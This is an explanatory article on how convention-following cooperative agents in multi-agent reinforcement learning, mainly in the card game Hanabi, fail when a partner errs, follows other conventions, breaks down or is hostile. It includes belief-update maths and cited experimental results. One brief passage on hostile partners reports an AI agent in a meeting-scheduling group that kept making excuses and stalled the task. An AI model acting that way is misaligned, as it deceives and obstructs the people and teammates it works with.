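# The perfect-teammate assumption in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how convention-following agents fail when a partner breaks the rules

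## What is the perfect-teammate assumption?

The perfect-teammate assumption is an agent's assumption that its partner acts deliberately, makes no errors and follows the same conventions as it does. It is common among software agents that learn to cooperate. The assumption lets an agent infer a lot from one small action, but the agent goes wrong whenever its partner errs, follows different rules or stops cooperating. Researchers study the assumption mostly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

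Suppose Alice and Bob have just started a game. The table is empty, and each colour has to start with its 1, so only 1s can be played. Alice points at one of Bob's cards and tells him it is red. Taken literally, the hint leaves five possibilities, red 1 to red 5. But players who learned the game from *Card Notes*, a page in an online guide to Hanabi conventions, infer that Alice wants Bob to play the card now, so it must be the red 1. Bob plays the card, which is the red 1, and the team scores a point using one hint.

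Now suppose Alice uses a rival system, described in the guide *Intro to Referential Sieve*, in which a colour hint means that the partner should play the card immediately to the left of the hinted card. In the guide's opening deal, Bob holds, from left to right, a blue 1, a red 3, a yellow 2, a green 4 and another yellow 2. Alice names red because she wants Bob to play the blue 1, which is a good move. If Bob reads hints the *Card Notes* way, he plays the red 3 instead, but that card doesn't fit yet. He cannot tell from the hint that Alice meant something else.

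Without a convention, that play works one time in three. Bob can see one red 4 in Alice's hand, which leaves nine red cards he cannot see, and three of those are 1s. If his partner shares a convention with him and applies it correctly, the play works every time. Bob can be certain of the play only if he assumes his partner will do both, which is the perfect-teammate assumption.

### The rules of Hanabi

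*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Antoine Bauza's card game Hanabi as a test problem for AI. Two to five players form one team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards (four in games of four or five players) and can see everyone else's cards but not their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

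On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and nobody can give a hint when there are none left. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores one token. A play succeeds if the card is the next one needed on its stack. Otherwise it is a misplay, and the card goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.

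The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the third life goes, or one round after somebody draws the last card. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, so 25 at most, and it is zero if the team has lost all its lives. (Much of the earlier research counted the cards on the stacks even after a third misplay. The experiments of Bard and colleagues suggest that this choice matters considerably when agents play with strangers, and probably little when they play with copies of themselves.)

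The rules also guarantee that a hint is true and complete. If Alice points out Bob's red cards, Bob also learns that his other cards are not red. This holds even if Alice is careless or wants the team to lose. Any mistake Bob makes in reading a hint must therefore come from what he inferred beyond its literal content, which is why Hanabi is so useful for studying the assumption.

### Why players need conventions

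Players have too few hints to name both the colour and the rank of every card they need to play. Doing that for 25 cards, one card at a time, would take 50 hints, and Bard and colleagues count at most 29 in a two-player game. The team starts with eight tokens and can usefully win back four by completing stacks, since the fifth completed stack ends the game. The rest have to come from discards. Of the 50 cards, 25 belong on the stacks. Ten cards are still in the players' hands when the deck runs out, and at most two of them can go on a stack in the final round, so the other eight never bring in a usable token. That leaves 17 discards, for a total of 8 + 4 + 17 = 29 hints.

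A single hint can identify several cards, which reduces the shortfall. But the hint that covers the most cards is often not the one the team needs. Early in the game, telling a partner about one playable 1 helps more than telling them about four blue cards of no immediate use. Board Game Arena, a site where people play Hanabi online, therefore tells its users that a team must agree on how to interpret hints, plays and discards, and that games go badly when teammates' interpretations differ a lot.

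Such an agreement is a convention, a shared rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which partners agree to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, so "green" also means "playable".

The added meaning can be much stranger. HatBot, a rule-based program that Bard and colleagues describe, works out a recommended action for every other player, adds up the recommendations' index numbers, and uses modular arithmetic to turn the sum into a choice of hint. Each partner can see every hand but their own, so they can work out what HatBot recommended to the others and use the remainder to recover their own recommendation. One hint therefore tells every other player what to do. WTFWThat, a program that uses a variant of this encoding, averages 24.89 points out of 25 in five-player games.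 A newcomer who took its hints literally would miss nearly all the information in them.

With two players, the benefit is smaller but still clear. Hu and colleagues trained an agent to rely on literal content alone, and it averaged 20.92 points with copies of itself. In the comparison by Bard and colleagues, the best two-player agent, which draws inferences from its partner's choices, averaged 23.92.

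People also rely heavily on conventions. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed 425 games between people on hanab.live and computed, for every play, the chance of a misplay given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The observed misplay rate was 26 percentage points lower than this prediction, a difference the paper calls the convention gap. On the same turns, the card that looked safest from the literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the card people chose failed 5.3% of the time. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) broke the same games down by situation. Plays made straight after a colour hint on the card, like Bob's, were 29% of the total, and their misplay rate was about 41 percentage points lower than the literal prediction.

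I would not read these figures as typical of casual play, because the hanab.live community publishes and teaches its conventions. A positive gap also does not prove that two players share a convention, since a partner who prefers to hint playable cards would produce one too.

If a convention requires a warning in some situation, a player who gets no warning infers that the situation has not arisen. In the *Referential Sieve* deal, Alice's system has her discard her leftmost card unless a hint directs her otherwise, and a few turns in, that card is a red 4. Bob spends his turn on a play and gives her no hint, so Alice concludes that the team can spare the card and discards it. *Hanabi*, a beginner's guide on the Board Game Arena forum, even blames your teammates if you discard something important: "it's THEIR fault, never yours!" But Bob would also have given no hint if he had simply overlooked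 the card.

### Policies, beliefs and partners

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has seen so far. Its belief is the probabilities it assigns to facts it cannot see, such as the cards in its own hand. In self-play, an agent trains or plays with copies of itself, and in cross-play, it plays with partners it did not train with. Researchers usually produce those partners by rerunning the same training code with a different random seed. This is a shortcut, because a real stranger would have written different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) compared eleven implementations of one training method and found no meaningful difference between testing with partners from different seeds and testing with partners from different implementations, but they tested only one game, Yokai.

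The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. All agents receive the same reward, but agent $i$ sees only its own observations. Its policy $\pi^i$ maps its history of observations and actions, $\tau^i$, to probabilities for its next action. The self-play score $J(\pi)$ is the total reward a team can expect from the joint policy $\pi$. Wolski and colleagues compute the cross-play score of two separately trained pairs by swapping partners, so that the first player of each pair joins the second player of the other, and averaging the expected rewards of the two mixed teams. An agent's belief, $P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi)$, is the probability of the full course of the game, including hidden cards, given its own history and assuming that everyone followed $\pi$.

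The perfect-teammate assumption lies in the choice of $\pi$ in that belief. An agent must assume some policy for its partner to infer the hidden cards from the partner's actions, and an agent trained only in self-play assumes the policy it trained with.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of designing a training method so that agents trained separately with it cooperate when they first meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without conferring, and they score one point if they pull the same one. An agent trained in self-play always matches its copy, but two agents from separate training runs match only one time in ten. If one lever pays 0.9 points instead of 1, two separately trained agents should both choose it, because it is the only lever they can tell apart from the rest.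 Self-play would never pick it, because self-play maximizes the score an agent gets with its copy.

Ad hoc teamwork is the wider problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners of any origin, without agreeing on rules beforehand. The agent may learn about its partners along the way. For Hanabi, Bard and colleagues proposed letting the agent watch ten games that its future teammates play among themselves. The two problems are no longer clearly separate. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) treats zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that recent work described as zero-shot coordination also tests agents with humans and with partners trained by other methods.

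### The three parts of the assumption

The perfect-teammate assumption is that the partner shares the agent's convention, follows it faithfully, and intends its actions to be informative. Any one of these can fail while the others hold, so it helps to consider them separately.

Shared convention means that the partner knows and uses the agent's convention. Some programmers write this assumption into the code by hand. SmartBot, another rule-based Hanabi program, tracks what each player publicly knows, assuming they all run its own policy. With a different partner, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible identity. When Bard and colleagues tried to pair it with learning agents, it crashed every time because those agents made moves that its code treats as impossible.

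Faithful execution means that the partner carries out the convention without error. The Bayesian Action Decoder, a learning agent from *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018), assumes this when it updates its beliefs. All players know the policy in force, and after each action the agent keeps only those hidden hands for which that policy would have produced the action. The update therefore sets the error rate ε to zero, where ε is the probability that a partner takes an action its convention forbids.

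Informative intent means that the partner chose every action, and every omission, to tell the agent something. Bard and colleagues give an example in which a player hears that one card is red. The player can infer that the card is playable, since the partner would otherwise have little reason to mention it. The player may also ask why the partner named the colour and not the rank, and infer from the missing rank hint that it would also have pointed at a second 1, one that is not playable. Some players make informative intent an explicit rule. According to *The Two Types of Clues*, from the same guide as *Card Notes*, clues in that group "always have a specific meaning", and *Summary / Cheat Sheet* describes a hint to play as a promise.

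Informative intent is false for a partner who picks one of Bob's card positions at random and names that card's colour or rank. Such hints are true and sometimes useful, but they carry no information beyond their literal content. Fukushima and colleagues prove that if all of a partner's choices are like this, depending on the hidden cards only through the literal content they reveal, then the convention gap is zero on average.

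For a trained agent, informative intent adds little to the other two claims. Its policy covers every situation, so if the partner has the same policy and executes it, each action carries information whether or not anyone meant it to. Human conventions, however, have gaps. According to one guide that Bard and colleagues quote, nobody could write down the best solution to each situation. When the written rules don't cover a situation, players ask why their partner would act that way. Chained inferences such as the finesse, in which a player learns about their own hand from an apparently senseless hint to somebody else, depend on the partner having a good reason for the action.

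### Five ways a partner can deviate

A deviation is any action that a partner following the agent's conventions would not take. The five kinds below violate different parts of the assumption, though several can produce the same hint about the same red 3.

A slip is a failure of faithful execution, in which a partner who shares the convention accidentally takes the wrong action. For example, Bob holds a playable green 1 and a red 3, and Alice means to say "green" but says "red". *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies the same problem in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and noise sometimes flips the choice. An agent retaliates too much if it cannot represent the possibility that its opponent meant to cooperate but defected by mistake.

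A partner with a different convention may be careful, skilled and eager to help, like the Alice who plays *Referential Sieve*. The players lack only a shared convention, but this makes them misunderstand every hint of the same kind. Trained agents also differ in their conventions. Bard and colleagues examined agents from separate runs of one algorithm and found that one used colour hints to tell its partner that they could probably discard their fourth card, while another used the different colours to indicate which card to play. Teams that mix such agents score far lower than each agent does with a copy of itself.

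Weaker skill can break any of the three parts. A beginner who never learned a rule does not share the convention. One who learned it may still fail to apply it. According to *Card Notes*, the most common beginner's mistake is not writing down what a hint implied and forgetting it later in the game. A beginner who does not notice that Bob is about to discard a valuable card stays silent without intending to tell him anything. People seem to make allowances for this. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which people reason through fewer steps when they expect less experienced partners. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the blog post that announced the Hanabi research software, reports that players in new groups take fewer risks and may avoid finesses altogether. The agents of that time did not adjust, and kept to conventions that were "both intricate and quite rigid".

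In a breakdown, the partner's actions stop depending on the game in any useful way, for instance because its software has failed. Faithful execution fails for the rest of the game, and informative intent fails with it. Hanabi partly masks this, since the rules still demand a legal action every turn and a broken partner's hints are still true. Bob can go on using their literal content, but there is almost nothing else in them. When Fukushima and colleagues simulated a partner that chose among the legal hints at random, the convention gap was between 0.10 and 0.53 percentage points. (It is not exactly zero because the number of legal hints depends on the hand.)

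A hostile partner knows the convention and makes no errors, but acts to mislead. Alice points at the red 3 because Bob will play it. Only informative intent fails here. That the rest of the assumption holds makes things worse, because the better Alice knows how Bob reads hints, the more reliably she can make him misplay. Three such hints, out of the eight the team starts with, would be enough to end the game with a score of zero. Outside Hanabi, a hostile partner may not need to send a false signal. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) reports an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to schedule a meeting and one of them answered promptly but kept making excuses. The meeting often slipped past the week in question because nobody had specified how many participants were enough to go ahead.

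Research on unfamiliar partners mostly leaves out partners that break down or are hostile. Zero-shot coordination gives every agent the same reward. In Mirsky and colleagues' definition of ad hoc teamwork, teammates can contribute to the common task and have no aims that conflict with it. An agent could therefore do well on either problem and still have no defence against a partner that stops functioning or works against the team.

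Bob cannot tell from one misplayed red 3 which kind of deviation he has met, and each kind calls for a different response. If Alice slipped, he should keep reading her hints as before. If she follows another convention, he should reinterpret all her hints, including the earlier ones. If she has broken down, he should use only the literal content of her hints. If she is hostile, he should do the same and also stop treating her silence as permission to discard. To choose among these responses, Bob must have given each explanation some probability before the misplay, and an agent that fully holds the perfect-teammate assumption has given them none.

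## What happens to an agent's beliefs when a hint is a mistake?

An agent that assigns zero probability to mistakes treats a mistaken hint as proof of something false. The harm depends on how often the partner errs and how serious a misplay is.

### A hint as evidence

Bob cannot see his hand, so he gives each possible hand $h$ a probability $P(h)$. After Alice takes an action $a$, Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

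$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,\pi(a \mid h')}$$

The likelihood, $\pi(a \mid h)$, is the probability that Alice would take action $a$ if Bob held hand $h$. Bob cannot observe this probability, so he calculates it from the policy he assumes Alice follows. If he assumes the wrong policy, the formula usually still returns an answer, and it looks no different from a correct one.

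Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, write the rule with a second factor for what the game itself reveals. When Alice hints, this factor is 1 for every hand that fits the hint's literal content and 0 for all others. Bob therefore gets the literal content from the rules of the game and the conventional meaning from the policy he assumes Alice follows. If he assumed that Alice hinted without regard to his cards, he would learn only the literal content, which is roughly what off-belief learning aims for.

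Suppose one of Bob's cards is playable with probability 0.25. If it is playable, Alice always hints it. If it isn't, she hints it anyway with probability ε, the error rate. After the hint, Bob should believe that

$$P(\text{playable} \mid \text{hint}) = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75\,\varepsilon}$$

Now let a successful play gain one point and a misplay cost three.

| Error rate ε | Probability that the card is playable | Average gain from playing it |
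|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | +0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | +0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | +0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | −0.50 |

An agent that assumes ε = 0 plays the card in every row and expects to gain a full point each time. If its partner errs at a rate of 0.02, playing is still the right choice, but the agent slightly overestimates the gain. At a rate of 0.2, it loses half a point per hint on average.

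The break-even point is easiest to find with odds. Before the hint, the odds that the card is playable are 1 to 3, and the hint multiplies them by 1/ε. If a misplay loses $c$ times what a success gains, playing has positive expected value only when the new odds exceed $c$, which means ε must be below $1/(3c)$. For $c = 3$, this is 1/9, or about 0.11.

How much a misplay hurts the team also changes during the game. If the team has one life left and has scored 15 points, a misplay loses all 15, and the break-even error rate falls to 1/45, or about 0.02, so a partner who was reliable enough early in the game may not be reliable enough near the end.

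An agent can also be too cautious. An agent that assumed ε = 0.2 would refuse to play the card, and with a partner who never errs it would give up a point every time. The best value of ε to assume depends on the partner, and a later section covers agents that estimate ε during play.

The same formula applies to silence. Suppose the card Alice is about to discard is one the team needs with probability 0.25, and Bob warns her about such cards nine times in ten. If he gives no warning, the probability that the team needs the card is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.75), or about 3%. An agent that assumes ε = 0 puts it at zero. The assumption distorts the belief much less here than it did for a hint with the same error rate. Bob is silent whenever the card is expendable, which is most of the time, so a few oversights hardly change what Alice should infer from his silence.

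### When no hand fits

A probability of exactly zero is also a problem, because no later multiplication can raise it. Suppose Bob holds a red 3, and Alice says "red" when she meant "green". As before, Bob cannot see nine of the red cards: three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, a 4 and the 5. By the *Card Notes* convention the hinted card must be playable, and the only playable red card is a 1, so Bob gives the red 3 a probability of zero.

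Suppose a third player, Carol, sits between Alice and Bob and holds no red cards. She notices the slip and uses her turn to tell Bob that the same card is a 3. Taken literally, the two hints identify the card as the red 3. But Bob has already ruled out the red 3, and Carol's hint rules out every other card. The numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule are then both zero, so Bob's updated belief is undefined.

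If Bob assumes any positive error rate for both partners, the problem disappears. With ε = 0.02, the red 3 keeps a probability of about 1.3% after Alice's hint. Carol's hint eliminates every other card, so the red 3's probability rises to 100%. An error rate of one in a million would lead to the same answer.

Game theorists face the same gap when a player takes an action that the assumed strategies never produce. *Sequential Bayesian Learning with A Self-Interested Coordinator* (2023) fills it by giving the next agent a uniform prior over strategies the first player might have used. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) gives the actions small error probabilities, computes the beliefs, and takes the limit as those probabilities shrink to zero, which would leave Bob certain of the red 3.

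When all errors are equally likely, the most probable explanation in this limit is the one that needs the fewest errors, but several explanations can tie. In one of the paper's examples, a fifth player learns that two of the four earlier players deviated but not which two. The fifth player needs a belief about which two did, and the assumed strategies don't provide one.

SmartBot, the rule-based program from the previous section, tracks public knowledge so that it can play or discard a card its partners don't realise it has identified, which saves them a hint. Bard and colleagues warn that when its partners don't run the same policy, this tracking can give SmartBot false beliefs, as well as impossible ones like Bob's.

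False beliefs may well do more damage than an empty list of possible cards, because a program can detect an empty list but not one that contains the wrong cards. Bard and colleagues tried simple fixes for the crashes that occurred when SmartBot played with learning agents, but the teams scored zero points, likely because the fixes kept the program running without correcting its beliefs.

### Beliefs computed from an agreed policy

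The Bayesian Action Decoder and the search method SPARTA both compute beliefs explicitly, so we can see exactly where each relies on the partner.

The Bayesian Action Decoder keeps a public belief, which assigns probabilities to what each hidden card could be, using only what all players know. Each player can compute it separately and get the same result, so players don't have to model each other's beliefs about their own beliefs, and so on without end.

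The method uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only the public information. On each turn, the coordinator issues a list of instructions, one for each hand Alice might be looking at, so that her action can still depend on what she sees. Alice follows the instruction for the hand she actually sees. Bob also knows the list, so he can tell which hands fit her action.

This works only if Alice and Bob have the same list. The coordinator picks the list partly at random, so Foerster and colleagues give all players the same random seed before the game. The players must also run the same trained network and update the public belief in the same way. Even Alice's experiments during training are therefore public, and Bob never has to wonder whether an odd action was an accident.

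Foerster and colleagues found that about 40% of the information their agents had about hidden cards came from conventions. The rest came from the literal content of hints and from card counting. In one learned convention, "red" or "yellow" means that the partner's newest card is playable, and the partner plays that card next over 80% of the time. If Alice said "red" by accident, Bob would probably believe his newest card was playable and play it, regardless of which card was red.

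The agents sometimes try to play an unplayable card to tell their partner something, so an accidental misplay could mislead the partner as well as lose the team a life.

The method does include a small safeguard. For numerical stability, Foerster and colleagues mix the Bayesian belief with a belief based on literal content alone, which gets a weight of α = 0.01. In the single-card example, this gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.9925, the same figure Bob would reach by assuming that his partner errs once in 400 chances (ε ≈ 0.0025). They report that α = 0.1 also worked, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.027. These agents can evidently tolerate a little doubt about their partner, but either value still leaves Bob far too confident if the real error rate is 0.2.

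SPARTA starts from an existing policy, which Lerer and colleagues call the blueprint. All players know the blueprint and know that the others know it. In the simplest version, only one player searches, say Bob. When Alice acts, he works out what she would have done under the blueprint for each hand he might hold, and eliminates the hands for which she would have acted differently. On his own turn, he samples from the remaining hands, simulates the rest of the game after each possible action, and compares the average scores. He departs from the blueprint only if another action's average is more than 0.05 points higher than that of the blueprint's action.

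Search of this kind raised SmartBot's two-player average from 22.99 to 24.21 and the best learned blueprint's from 24.08 to 24.53. Lerer and colleagues also prove that search cannot lower the expected score, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows. But the blueprint is deterministic, so each action has a likelihood of either 1 or 0, and a single mistake by Alice may lead Bob to rule out the hand he actually holds.

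The method fails in the same way if Alice plays better than Bob expects. Suppose both players search independently. Alice finds an improvement on the blueprint and plays it, and Bob, who assumes that she followed the blueprint, draws the wrong conclusion about his cards. Lerer and colleagues report that players perform poorly when they search this way. In their solution, each player reproduces the other's search exactly, including its random seed. This can mean repeating the search for nearly ten million possible hands, so the players agree on a limit and use the blueprint when the number of hands exceeds it. The best team averaged 24.61 points.

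Lerer and colleagues acknowledge that SPARTA assumes perfect knowledge of the other agents' policies. They consider this reasonable for cars built by a single company or robots working together in a factory, where one designer controls every policy. No designer controls the policy of a person who joins the team. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that SPARTA's belief "may have null support when partners deviate even slightly", meaning that it gives every possible hand zero probability.

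Their agent for playing with people instead uses a learned belief, a technique from *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). A neural network is trained on games played by the blueprint to predict a player's own hand, one card at a time. The searching player samples hands from the network and discards any that contradict the visible cards or the literal content of the hints. If too few hands remain, the player follows the blueprint.

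In Bob's case, the network might keep proposing a red 1 after Carol has told him the card is a 3, and the filter would reject those hands. If the network sometimes proposed a red 3, Bob would recover. Otherwise, he would play the blueprint's move. Either outcome is better than a crash, but the blueprint may have been trained only with partners who never make mistakes.

A learned belief still becomes less accurate the more the partner differs from the one in the training games. Hu, Lerer and colleagues found that learned beliefs lose accuracy, and scores fall, when several players search at once. Hu, Wu and colleagues nevertheless let both players search independently when they generated training games. A penalty kept both players close to the same imitation of human play, so the learned belief remained a good approximation. This suggests that small deviations are manageable when the belief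 is approximate, even though a single one can break an exact belief.

Many agents have no explicit beliefs. A recurrent neural network takes in the history of the game and outputs an action, so it never has to divide zero by zero and always has a move to play. But Hu, Wu and colleagues warn that its actions after an unfamiliar history can be "arbitrarily bad". They add search during play because simulating even a few moves ahead exposes the worst mistakes.

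### How one mistake spreads

An ordinary mistaken hint misleads the player who receives it. Conventions that get more out of each hint can also mislead more players.

In a finesse, one hint gets two cards played. In an example from Bard and colleagues, the white 2 is the only playable 2, the red stack is empty, and one player, here Bob, holds the red 2. Carol again plays before him. Alice tells Bob that his card is a 2, so he assumes it is the white 2 and intends to play it.

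Carol can see that Bob's card is the red 2 and that playing it now would fail. The only good reason she can find for Alice's hint is that Carol herself holds the red 1, in a predictable position such as her newest card. She plays her newest card without knowing what it is. It is the red 1, so Bob can now play his red 2.

Suppose instead that Alice misread the table and thought the red 2 was already playable. Carol makes the same inference and plays her newest card, which is probably not the red 1 and may well be unplayable. Bob still believes he has the white 2, so he plays the red 2, which fails. If Carol's card also failed, the team has lost two of its three lives because of Alice's mistake.

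Bob could have saved the second life. Carol played a card she knew nothing about, and the best explanation is that she could see his 2 wasn't playable. But her play failed, which never happens in a correct finesse. To use this evidence, Bob must accept that somebody made a mistake, which an agent that assumes ε = 0 cannot do.

A finesse also needs a more reliable partner than an ordinary hint does. Say Carol cannot see 35 of the cards, and three of them are red 1s. The odds that her newest card is a red 1 are then 3 to 32. Assume that Alice always gives the finesse when it is available, and gives the same hint by mistake with probability ε when it isn't. If a misplay is again three times as bad as a success is good, Carol should play only if ε is below (3/32)/3, or about 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary hint. A convention achieves more when it gets a less likely card played, but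 following it is then worthwhile only if mistaken hints are rarer.

Hat-guessing programs can mislead the whole table at once. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015) sets out the scheme that HatBot uses, for five players with four cards each. Every hand has a recommendation numbered from 0 to 7. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" the same cards. The player giving the hint adds up the recommendations for the other four and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8:

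$$s \equiv r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4 \pmod 8$$

The choice of hint conveys $s$. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player on the left means 0 to 3, and a colour hint to the same players means 4 to 7. Player $i$ subtracts the recommendations for the other three receivers:

$$r_i \equiv s - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j \pmod 8$$

Now suppose the player giving the hint gets one recommendation wrong by $d$. The hint conveys $s + d$. Each receiver subtracts the correct numbers for the other three and is left with

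$$(s + d) - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j \equiv r_i + d \pmod 8$$

This is true for all four receivers, so everyone's recommendation shifts by the same amount, including the three that the player worked out correctly. (If a receiver miscounts instead, only that receiver decodes the wrong recommendation.)

In the paper's example, the recommendations are 0, 4, 0 and 2. They add up to 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third player on the left. The table adds two possible mistakes. In the first, the player mistakes the last recommendation for a 3. In the second, the player adds correctly but names a rank instead of a colour, which shifts the total by 4.

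| Receiver | Correct recommendation | After a miscount of 1 | After naming a rank instead of a colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Play card 1 | Play card 2 | Discard card 1 |
| Second | Discard card 1 | Discard card 2 | Play card 1 |
| Third | Play card 1 | Play card 2 | Discard card 1 |
| Fourth | Play card 3 | Play card 4 | Discard card 3 |

The mistake in the last column turns every play into a discard and vice versa. The second receiver's first card is a copy of one already played, so playing it will certainly lose a life.

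The scheme protects against some errors, but not against mistaken hints. A correct recommendation can go out of date, for example when two players are both told to play a red 2 and the first one does. The second player therefore plays only if the team has made fewer than two errors. In simulations where everyone followed the scheme, teams often made two errors but never a third.

The first play after a hint has no such check, because it cannot fail when the hint is correct. If the hint was miscounted, the play can fail, and a team that has already made two errors then loses the game with a score of zero if it does.

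HatBot's mistakes are short-lived because the next hint replaces all the recommendations. The paper's second scheme, which WTFWThat uses in a modified form, instead conveys information about the cards themselves, and players build on that information in later turns. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), a blog post by SmartBot's programmer, describes how each player adds the decoded answers to a store of common knowledge. After a miscount, the players' stores no longer match.

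Suppose the players know that one of Bob's cards is among 16 possibilities, which they have divided into eight numbered pairs. His card is a blue 4, so the correct number is 1, for "blue 4 or green 1". A miscount by one makes him decode 2, for "green 2 or green 3". The others can see his hand and compute the correct number, so they record the first pair while Bob records the second. If the next hint is about the same card, it identifies one card from the pair. Everyone else reads it as the first card in their pair, the blue 4. Bob reads it as the first card in his and becomes certain that he holds a green 2, even though the second hint contained no mistake.

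## Why does self-play leave agents unprepared for deviating partners?

Self-play scores an agent only on how well it plays with copies of itself, so training does not penalize a policy that fails with other partners. The agent also rarely encounters the situations that a mistaken or unfamiliar partner would create.

### What self-play maximizes

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the self-play objective as the team's expected return:

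$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\tau \mid \pi)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the full course of a game, $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. The same policy $\pi$ fills every seat, so if $\pi$ scores 24 with copies of itself and zero with any other partner, $J(\pi)$ is still 24.

The objective also weights each game by its probability under $\pi$. If hinted cards never fail when everyone follows $\pi$, then $J$ does not depend on how Bob responds when one fails, so the objective does not reward a sensible response more than an absurd one.

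### Arbitrary conventions

Hanabi's rules treat the five colours alike. If a trained team uses "red" to mean "your newest card is playable", swapping red and blue everywhere in its policy produces a team that scores exactly as well. There are 120 ways to rearrange five colours, so one policy can have up to 119 equally good variants. The variant a training run finds depends on its random starting weights and on chance early in training.

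A team's convention is hard to change one move at a time. If Alice tries "blue" where she used to say "red", Bob interprets it by the old convention, the team does badly, and Alice learns not to repeat it. The team would have done just as well as before if both players had switched together. Bard and colleagues warn that agents exploring this way misjudge signals, because a signal's meaning depends on every other situation in which the team uses it.

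A team can even get stuck without any useful signals. In a babbling equilibrium, players don't choose hints to convey information and their partners ignore the hints, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

Self-play also lets a team build conventions on top of other conventions without limit. In an example from Hu and colleagues, players first agree that a certain hint marks a playable card, then use *not* playing that card to signal something more urgent. A partner who missed the original hint would send the second signal by accident.

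### Missing situations

An agent can fail even with a partner whose convention it shares. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a partner that learned alongside it. Delays reduced the pair's reward, so the partner always started its offer at once. The robot completed 95% of handovers in one training run and 87% in another. When the researchers delayed the same partner by one second and changed nothing else, success fell to 6% and 34%.

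In the first run, the robot normally met the parcel with an open hand and got a stable grasp 99% of the time. With the late partner, it reached too early and its hand was already 42% closed when it touched the parcel. It got a stable grasp only 13% of the time.

Each robot also did well with the other run's partner (96% and 79.5%), since both partners started immediately, so the two runs had not learned clashing conventions. A cross-play test between them would have missed most of the problem. Saved versions of earlier partners didn't help either, because they all had the same timing. The robots had lacked experience with late starts. After extra training with random delays of up to a second, they handled the one-second delay 93.5% and 89% of the time, compared with 28% and 33.5% after the same amount of extra training without delays.

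*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates the same cause in a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob then guesses the animal from the bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so he can guess correctly whichever button she presses. But agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that his own Alice usually lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

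They then tested Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering dishes. Ten agents trained in ordinary self-play. Ten more also trained only with copies of themselves, but their episodes began from situations that had come up when members of the group played together. Three kitchens showed large differences:

| Kitchen | Ordinary: with a copy | Ordinary: with the others | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with the others |
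|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that situations missing from training explain most of the failures in Overcooked. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8, but weaker for Coordination Ring, where it shrank only from 118 to 71. The varied starts also came from games with the same agents that were later test partners, so agents might still do poorly with complete strangers.

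In a fourth kitchen, Cramped Room, ordinary agents lost only two points when paired with each other, but this does not guarantee that agents will do well there with other kinds of partner. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) found that a briefly trained team's return in the same kitchen fell from 18.5 to 3.0 when unfamiliar partners, some of them scripted, joined it.

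Both cooks in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, so they have little need to signal. In Hanabi, wider experience would help Bob recover from a failed play, but he still would not know which of two conventions a new partner is using when they say "red".

### Values that include the partner's reply

Many agents learn by Q-learning, which estimates the expected return from each action. In the independent version, each agent treats its partner as part of the environment. If Bob always plays the card Alice hints, her estimate for that hint includes the point he will score. With a partner who doesn't respond, the same hint may waste a token, but her estimate doesn't change until she retrains.

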